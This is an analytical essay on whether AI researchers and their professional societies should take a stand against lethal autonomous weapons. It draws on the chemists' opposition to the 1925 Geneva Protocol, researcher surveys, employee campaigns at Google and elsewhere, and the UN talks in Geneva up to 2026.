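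A professional society that takes a position may also endorse autonomous weapons, the outcome Russell fears. He leaves members free to vote for the weapons, and an endorsement from the field's experts would help the makers far more than silence would. American chemists endorsed chemical weapons in 1925.

### What earlier scientists did

Russell wrote in 2022 that AI researchers should take a stand "just as physicists stood against nuclear weapons, chemists against chemical weapons". The open letter claims more cautiously that chemists and biologists have "broadly supported" the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, but neither claim is true of chemists in the 1920s.

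In June 1925 the United States and 29 other countries signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. On 3 August the governing council of the American Chemical Society passed a resolution against it. Over a thousand members at the society's meeting in Los Angeles declared the ban a menace to humanity and to American safety, according to the Auckland Star's *Poison in War* (1925). They accused pacifists of undermining national defence, and argued that giving up gas meant abandoning humane methods for "the old butchery of attack". Arkin makes a similar but more cautious argument for robots that might spare civilians.

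The chemists had a stake in the outcome. At least 500 of the society's members had served in the army's wartime Chemical Warfare Service, whose survival was in doubt in peacetime. The society lobbied every senator, and in December 1926 the State Department withdrew the protocol from the Senate without a vote. President Coolidge's administration shared the blame, since it had let about 18 months pass before the debate and had failed to enlist the support of the army and navy.

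The society's resolution stood for 45 years, during which individual scientists organised against it. In September 1966 the Harvard biologists John Edsall and Matthew Meselson (1966) asked colleagues to collect signatures for a letter to President Johnson on chemical and biological weapons. The letter criticised the American use of tear gas and anti-crop chemicals in Vietnam and warned about deadlier weapons. Joel Kramer's *Over 5000 Scientists Ask President To Ban Chemical-Biological Warfare* reports that scientists delivered it to the White House in February 1967 with over 5,000 signatures, including those of 17 Nobel Prize winners and 129 members of the National Academy of Sciences. In a covering letter, Felix Bloch, Konrad Bloch and colleagues, including chemists from Harvard and Yale, urged the United States to join the Geneva Protocol, which the chemists' main professional society still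 officially opposed.

The society changed sides in September 1970, after President Nixon had sent the protocol back to the Senate. The society's president, Alan Nixon (1973), wrote to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the board had voted, with one dissent, to support ratification without qualification. That put the society at odds with the administration, which held that the protocol still permitted tear gas and herbicides in war. About 70% of the society's members worked in industry. The United States ratified the protocol in 1975.

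Physicists were divided from the start over using the atomic bomb. Franck's committee advised demonstrating it before any use on a city, as Wellerstein (2012) explains in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, and saw international control as the only way to stop an arms race, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Five days later, in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used. But they also recognised an "obligation to our nation" to use it to save American lives, and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Both groups wrote in secret, so they are poor precedents for a public stand.

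The best-known public stand was a manifesto against nuclear war that the philosopher Bertrand Russell released in July 1955 and Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its eleven signatories, most of them physicists, said they were speaking as human beings rather than as members of a nation or creed, and they represented no society.

Ganascia and colleagues are therefore right to dispute the comparison. They note that French and German chemists developed the gases of the First World War, that many great physicists worked in military nuclear laboratories, and that the ban on chemical weapons came from public horror at their use. Earlier professions may have failed in their duty, so this history does not prove that AI researchers have none. But most of its examples are of individuals and small groups acting without their professional societies. The American Chemical Society is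 the exception, and it opposed the Geneva Protocol for decades.

### Expertise, dissent and defence work

Chemists in 1925 knew more about poison gas than senators did, but that did not make them good judges of whether to ban it. Compton and the other panel members acknowledged this limit of technical expertise when they disclaimed any "special competence" in the political, social and military questions that atomic power raised.

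Russell's main worry, about weapons cheap enough to launch by the million, is only partly a forecast about engineering, as Scharre's objections to the film showed. Even on the engineering, his robotics colleagues' timetable was far too short. A professional society could more easily defend a narrower statement about what the weapons can do, how they fail and what inspectors could verify.

Ganascia and colleagues set a stricter standard. They argue that when scientists speak as a community, their knowledge must "fully" justify the message, or the public may doubt them next time. Under that standard, scientists could hardly ever warn of a danger before it arrived. Ganascia and colleagues' own paper does not meet it. They predict that the difficulty of turning the laws of war into mathematics will delay the weapons, "perhaps indefinitely", but an army can skip that step, as the attack on Zaporizhzhia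 suggests. They also credit the United States with a ten-year moratorium on autonomous weapons from 2012, although the American delegation in Geneva explicitly kept open the option of acquiring them.

A society must also consider the members who disagree. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives some idea of how many there were in September and October 2019. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. They asked each respondent about two of three military uses of AI.

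| Work by other researchers on | Strongly opposed | Mean score (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 |
| Surveillance tools | 20% | −0.3 |
| Military logistics | 6% | +0.5 |

If their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Those who would resign or threaten to made up 42% of the respondents who opposed such work, so about three quarters of the sample must have opposed it at least somewhat.

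A vote at the time would probably have gone against the weapons, but the survey is not conclusive. Zhang and colleagues asked about doing the work, and a person can oppose that without wanting a treaty or a statement from a professional society. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics, and they could threaten to resign without having to follow through. The answers also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have changed some minds about what armies need. Roughly a quarter of the sample did not oppose the work. A society could represent that minority honestly by publishing the count and a dissenting statement, rather than claiming to speak for everyone.

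Some dissenters will work in defence, and Russell has some sympathy with them. He wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that scientists owe some help to the soldiers who would die defending them, and that military AI might improve the detection of surprise attacks. He wants professional societies to oppose autonomous weapons, but he does not ask them to avoid all military work.

The obligation can also be a reason to support the weapon. The 1945 panel appealed to it when they endorsed using the bomb, and a Ukrainian engineer could appeal to it now to justify drones that withstand jamming. Russell would answer that the enemy will soon have the same drones, but this long-run argument may not persuade an engineer whose friends are at the front this year.

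In *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, Welsh (2015) gave another reason for not signing the open letter. He read it as a call for researchers to keep their hands clean, when they were best placed to make the weapons more ethical. He mocked the idea that war would "tarnish" a field that Alan Turing had helped to found while breaking codes at Bletchley Park. He thought researchers should read the Australian military's manual on the law of armed conflict, work out which of a soldier's duties a machine can perform, and decide policy by experiment.

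Welsh's programme is compatible with what Russell asks of societies, since their members could study safer weapons and still vote on whether to ban them. But it does not address Russell's main fear, because even experiments that might show a robot can tell a soldier from a child could not show who will own such robots in ten years, or how many they will have.

### What advocacy does to credibility

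Opponents of a society's position often warn that researchers who campaign will lose the public's trust. In 2017, John Kotcher and colleagues tested a version of this claim by showing 1,235 American adults one of six Facebook posts each by a fictional climate scientist. The posts ranged from a plain report of a finding to a call for a particular policy. Only the call for more nuclear power stations reduced the scientist's credibility. Respondents seem to have objected to that policy rather than to advocacy in general.

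Institutions may risk more than individual researchers when they take a public position. Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. Floyd Zhang later tested the effect in an online experiment with 4,260 participants. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted Nature much less and requested fewer of its articles about Covid vaccines. Their trust in scientists in general also fell. Biden supporters hardly changed their views.

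A society's statement on weapons falls between these cases. People rely on the society for neutral information, as they do on Nature, but it would be taking sides on a treaty rather than a candidate. Both experiments measured the reactions of ordinary people, whereas the societies would mainly be addressing diplomats and defence ministries, whose trust may be harder to keep. In Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues' survey, respondents who did research in the United States gave the US military an average trust rating of 0.73 out of 3, while the American public gave it 1.56. Officers who know this may discount what the researchers tell them about weapons.

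### How researchers frame the duty now

Since 2024, researchers have used position papers at ICML to revive the case for getting involved. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) would ideally like a full ban on weapons that make lethal decisions without direct human involvement, but think the time for discussing one is "increasingly in the past". They assume for the sake of argument that the weapons cause no extra civilian deaths, but worry that governments will start more wars if fewer of their own soldiers die in them.

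They also appeal to researchers' interests, warning that governments may censor papers and restrict visas once AI is central to defence. They cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who went on to build China's rocket programme. They want researchers to press for limits on the weapons, and universities and companies to declare publicly how much military collaboration they will accept. They ask universities to examine military funding as carefully as money from industry, not to give it up. Self-interest may well get more researchers to speak, but it also gives outsiders a reason to be suspicious, as they should have been of the chemists in 1925.

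A year later the emphasis had moved from opposing the weapons to helping regulate them. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, who include a scholar at the US Army War College, want AI researchers involved at every stage of regulation. They propose extra oversight for any military system that depends on machine learning, carries risks specific to machine learning, and contributes to decisions about lethal force. This would cover software that only recommends targets, which Russell's definition leaves out.

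Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, go further. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They argue that arms control has reduced earlier dangers but that diplomats lack the tools to apply it to AI, so AI researchers must help invent them. Their example is a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nobody has an equivalent test for what an AI model will do. They suggest the Pugwash Conferences, the meetings of scientists that grew out of the 1955 manifesto, as a model for cooperation.

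This duty differs from the one Russell described in 2015 because researchers would contribute work instead of a vote. It largely avoids the objection about expertise, because designing such tests is technical work. It also depends on states wanting an agreement in the first place. Fujimoto and Benz concede that negotiators have failed for decades to add formal verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, and that software may be even harder to inspect.

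One of their proposals is to monitor the computing power that armies use for AI. That might help with the large models they mostly discuss, which advise commanders, but it would do little about small drones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues reported in 2024 that the V-Bat, an American drone that can swarm autonomously, needs a chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second. The threshold for American export controls at the time was 48 times higher.

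## What researchers' advocacy has achieved

In 2015 Russell asked the professional societies for debates, position papers and a members' vote. The societies have since held debates and published papers. None of AAAI, ACM or IEEE is known to have held a members' vote on autonomous weapons or adopted a position on them.

Russell was still urging AI researchers to take a stand on autonomous weapons in 2022. He wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that IEEE, which has 400,000 members, was developing a policy position and that he was starting to put together a task force at ACM. Neither effort has a known result.

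### Codes, panels and frameworks

AAAI's code of professional ethics came closest to the code of conduct that Russell first suggested in 2013. AAAI's Executive Council adapted it from ACM's code and adopted it in January 2019. It does not mention weapons, but it requires those responsible for harm that is "an intentional part of the system" to ensure that the harm is ethically justified. A member who believes that self-defence justifies a lethal quadcopter could therefore build one without breaking the code, whereas Russell's proposed rule against designing algorithms that can decide to kill would have forbidden it.

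ACM's US Technology Policy Committee can take positions of its own, though they do not necessarily represent ACM's. Its annual report, ACM (2024), lists eleven statements, letters and comments for the year to June 2024, on subjects from accessible websites to copyright, but none on weapons. The committee held a webinar on autonomous weapons in April 2024. ACM's *Death by Algorithm* (2024) announced a panel that included Arkin, a retired air force general and a retired army colonel, but none of the leading advocates of a ban. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article in the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM, goes further and sets out a ten-point plan for banning at least some of the weapons, but it does not commit the society.

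IEEE has produced more material than the other two. The first version of its AI ethics guidelines had a twelve-page chapter on autonomous weapons. About 1,000 people worked on the 2019 edition. The roboticist Daniel Koditschek noted in *Toward Roboticists' Ethics for Robots' Design and Use* (2021) that its contents do not necessarily reflect IEEE's position. The ethics committee of IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society also published an opinion piece on the weapons by Righetti et al. (2018), part of a series meant to be objective and balanced.

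A group at the University of Pennsylvania wanted the robotics society to go further. In *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems* (2021), Miracchi, Horowitz and Koditschek praised ad hoc letters like the one from 2015 but thought a whole discipline's consensus would have more effect. They planned for working groups to draft positions, the society's ethics committee to develop them, and its executive committee to consider endorsing them. About 200 people registered for a workshop in Philadelphia in May 2022, and about 75 attended. *Report on the ICRA'22 Workshop on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), by the organisers Koditschek, Titus and Hamilton, still describes a contribution from the discipline as a long-term goal. The GRASP Lab's page on the project lists that report and two meetings, but no position.

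The group did not have to persuade all of IEEE. The board of directors approves positions on behalf of the whole membership, but according to IEEE's *Policy Positions* (2026), smaller units may issue statements in their own field that are consistent with IEEE's global policies.

Two talks at the workshop help explain why IEEE has concentrated on technical guidance. Ariel Conn, who had defended *Slaughterbots* with Russell, said that delegations in Geneva roughly agreed on the need for meaningful human control, but that it was very hard to turn the phrase into practical terms, much less into code. Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics recommended rules that require features over rules that prohibit them, because a manufacturer can more easily prove that a feature is present than absent. A 2021 report from IEEE's standards body had already sorted more than 60 such problems into ten categories.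 Its successor, IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), identifies the technical considerations needed to meet legal requirements at each stage of a military system's life. This work is useful and similar to what Fujimoto and Benz now ask of researchers, but it leaves open whether anyone should build the weapons.

The German Informatics Society's AI chapter (FBKI) published a statement against lethal autonomous weapons in November 2021, which is listed in its *Statements of the Chapter*.

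### Pressure on employers

Researchers have had quicker results with universities and companies. In 2018 the Korean university KAIST opened a centre with Hanwha Systems, an arms company, and 50 researchers from other institutions announced a boycott, saying they would not collaborate with any part of KAIST if it developed lethal autonomous weapons. KAIST immediately replied that it would not develop such weapons and that it rejected them on ethical and other grounds. Human Rights Watch (2018) reported this reply to delegates in Geneva the following week.

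The boycott required little of its organisers but threatened KAIST with the loss of international partners, which a research university badly needs. It led KAIST to commit publicly to not building autonomous weapons. KAIST presented its reply as a clarification, so the university may never have intended to build them, and the reply did not end its partnership with Hanwha.

In July 2018, more than 2,400 individuals and 160 companies pledged not to help build lethal autonomous weapons, according to IT Pro's *Tech pioneers vow not to develop AI-controlled weapons*. Signatories of the 2015 letter had made no such promise and had only asked governments to act. The 2018 signatories also agreed that people should never delegate the decision to take a life to a machine, according to the text reprinted in the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018).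 The pledge's effect is difficult to measure, because those most willing to sign were probably those least likely to build the weapons.

In March 2018 Google's staff learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 of them signed a letter against it in April. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. In October it also withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract. Maven was not an autonomous weapon by Russell's definition, so the staff had won a broader concession than he wanted from governments.

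The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In February 2025, less than seven years after making its weapons pledge, Google removed it from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who had signed the 2015 letter, co-wrote the announcement.

### Scarce talent and a common front

The best-known explanation of the early successes is *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) by Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The paper traces researchers' influence to their shared culture and to the bargaining power they have because AI talent is scarce and in high demand.

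One source of AI researchers' influence is their cohesion as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about a problem and a policy aim. Such networks are most persuasive when an issue is new and uncertain, when they can reach decision-makers early, and when they are more united than their opponents. AI researchers fitted this description well in 2015, since they attended the same few conferences and governments had hardly begun to form views on autonomous weapons.

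The other source is bargaining power, which depends on how much each side can hurt the other by refusing to agree and how well it can bear its own losses. Companies were paying AI specialists with little experience $300,000 to $500,000 a year and could not easily replace them. Google also depended on the goodwill of consumers, while Palantir, a contractor, relies on a few large clients.

In an appendix, Belfield adds that employees can act as "veto players", whose agreement is necessary for any change. If the government, company managers and researchers must all consent before AI companies build weapons, researchers can prevent it by withholding their labour.

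Belfield chose these cases to illustrate activism, not to test a theory. Staff at several technology companies protested against contracts with US immigration agencies in 2018 with much less success, although their skills were in similar demand. Scarce skills may be necessary for this kind of influence, but they do not seem to be enough. Belfield also warned that the supply of specialists would grow, that a larger group might be less united, and that those who favoured working with armies might become more cohesive than those who opposed it. Google's reversal is consistent with that warning, but it does not show which of these changes was responsible.

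In a 2026 dispute, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, but did not rule them out for the future. The government responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

Google and OpenAI employees published a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to refuse the same two uses. Employees also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. This was more cohesion than Belfield had described, since they were defending their employer's competitor. OpenAI's management still made its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said protected the same limits.

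The government had applied the label under two statutes with separate routes to review, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two sets of proceedings. A court ruled for the company in August 2026, and an appeals court ruled against it in September. A loss under one statute does not cancel a win under the other. The legal dispute was about how the government may treat a supplier that refuses certain uses, so neither ruling settles whether fully autonomous weapons are acceptable.

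The dispute exposes a weakness in the idea that researchers hold a veto. Google's staff could stop Google from working on Maven, and Anthropic could decide what to sell, but neither could stop the Pentagon from turning to another supplier. Vetoing the weapons themselves would require every capable company to refuse, including those, such as Palantir, that have less to fear from consumers. The government can also punish a supplier much more severely than 50 professors can punish a university.

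Signed letters have become a common tool in AI politics. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute used one to call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development.

### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

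States took up autonomous weapons in the CCW in late 2013 and met informally for three years. According to the Future of Life Institute (2017), 123 of them agreed in December 2016 to begin formal talks in a group of governmental experts, and 19 wanted a ban by then. The founders and chief executives of nearly 100 AI and robotics companies wrote to the UN in August 2017, on the day the group had been due to start work. The group first met that November.

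Support for a ban grew slowly. The World Economic Forum counted 26 countries in favour of some type of ban in 2018, and Russell counted 30 in 2022. In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed guiding principles and told the experts to consider possible measures.

The campaign's best chance in the CCW seemed to be the treaty's review conference in December 2021. Human Rights Watch (2021) asked states to agree there to negotiate a new protocol, or to start negotiations elsewhere if that failed. The conference reached no such agreement. Russell wrote that the United States and Russia had together prevented any discussion of a legally binding instrument, and that the United States had proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead. He expected the issue to move to the UN General Assembly, where one state cannot block a decision.

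Researchers' advocacy has had some effect. In October 2022 the United States joined an Austrian-led statement at the UN that called for "appropriate control, judgment, and involvement" by humans, as Kimball (2022) reported in *U.S. Joins Call for Limits on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The wording was loose enough for a government that opposed a treaty to accept. The General Assembly then asked for states' views, which the Secretary-General summarised in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Stop Killer Robots found 47 states in favour of some form of prohibition or regulation. According to Arms Control Today's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, the group listed China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States as opposed or undecided. A treaty without these countries would not bind many of the armies most able to build the weapons.

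Meanwhile, the experts in Geneva kept working on their draft text. On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave the experts two years to draw them up, but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

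The agreement can be read as progress because, after 13 years of discussion, states that had refused even to talk about a treaty accepted a deadline for writing rules and left open the possibility that the rules would be binding. The Future of Life Institute, which hosted the 2015 letter, considers the agreement empty.

The institute's harsh view is better supported so far. The experts had already spent years discussing possible measures and had a detailed draft, so an instruction to develop rules changes their task less than it might seem. The agreement also falls short of the mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that campaigners sought in 2021. If the experts still need consensus in 2028, Russia or the United States will be able to block such a mandate then too. The deadline will matter mainly if it forces reluctant governments to reject a finished text in public, which might persuade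 the others to negotiate a treaty without them, as states did over landmines.

### What would have happened anyway

The talks would probably have taken place without the researchers' letter, because the campaign and the CCW meetings had both begun before anyone signed it. Belfield, however, credits the AI community with key roles in persuading arms control groups to adopt the issue and in establishing the UN process. That may be true of the few researchers involved early, but it cannot be true of the thousands who first took a public position in July 2015.

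Researchers' support may have helped bring about the formal talks agreed 17 months later. It is hard to tell, because three rounds of informal meetings and steady lobbying by campaigners were also leading towards such talks. Researchers had a clearer effect on what people argued about. Russell made cheap mass attacks a central issue, and he recalls that stills from *Slaughterbots* gradually began to replace pictures of the Terminator in news stories.

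The researchers' advocacy did not remove the main obstacle, opposition from the United States and Russia. The war in Ukraine has since demonstrated small drones to governments much more vividly than any letter could, and has given those governments a strong military reason to want them. If the 2026 agreement leads to a treaty, it will be difficult to separate the researchers' influence from the war's.

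It is much easier to show that researchers changed an employer's conduct than that they influenced governments in the CCW. KAIST received a specific demand from people it needed and answered within days. Google's managers gave up Maven about two months after their staff objected, and no other explanation fits the timing as well. A CCW decision needs the consent of more than 120 governments, each under pressure from its army, allies and rivals, and few of them lose anything by disappointing computer scientists.

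The changes easiest to attribute to researchers have done the least to limit autonomous weapons. A company can reverse its policy, as Google did, and an army can find another supplier. Russell pursued a treaty because it would be much harder to escape.

Russell concluded in 2022 that policy advocacy, public outreach and small meetings of experts had "all yielded little progress so far", but he still had hopes for the professional societies. Since AAAI, ACM and IEEE have no known position, nobody can say how much their taking one would influence a reluctant government. The German chapter's statement is a poor test of this, because the German government already opposed letting machines decide to kill.
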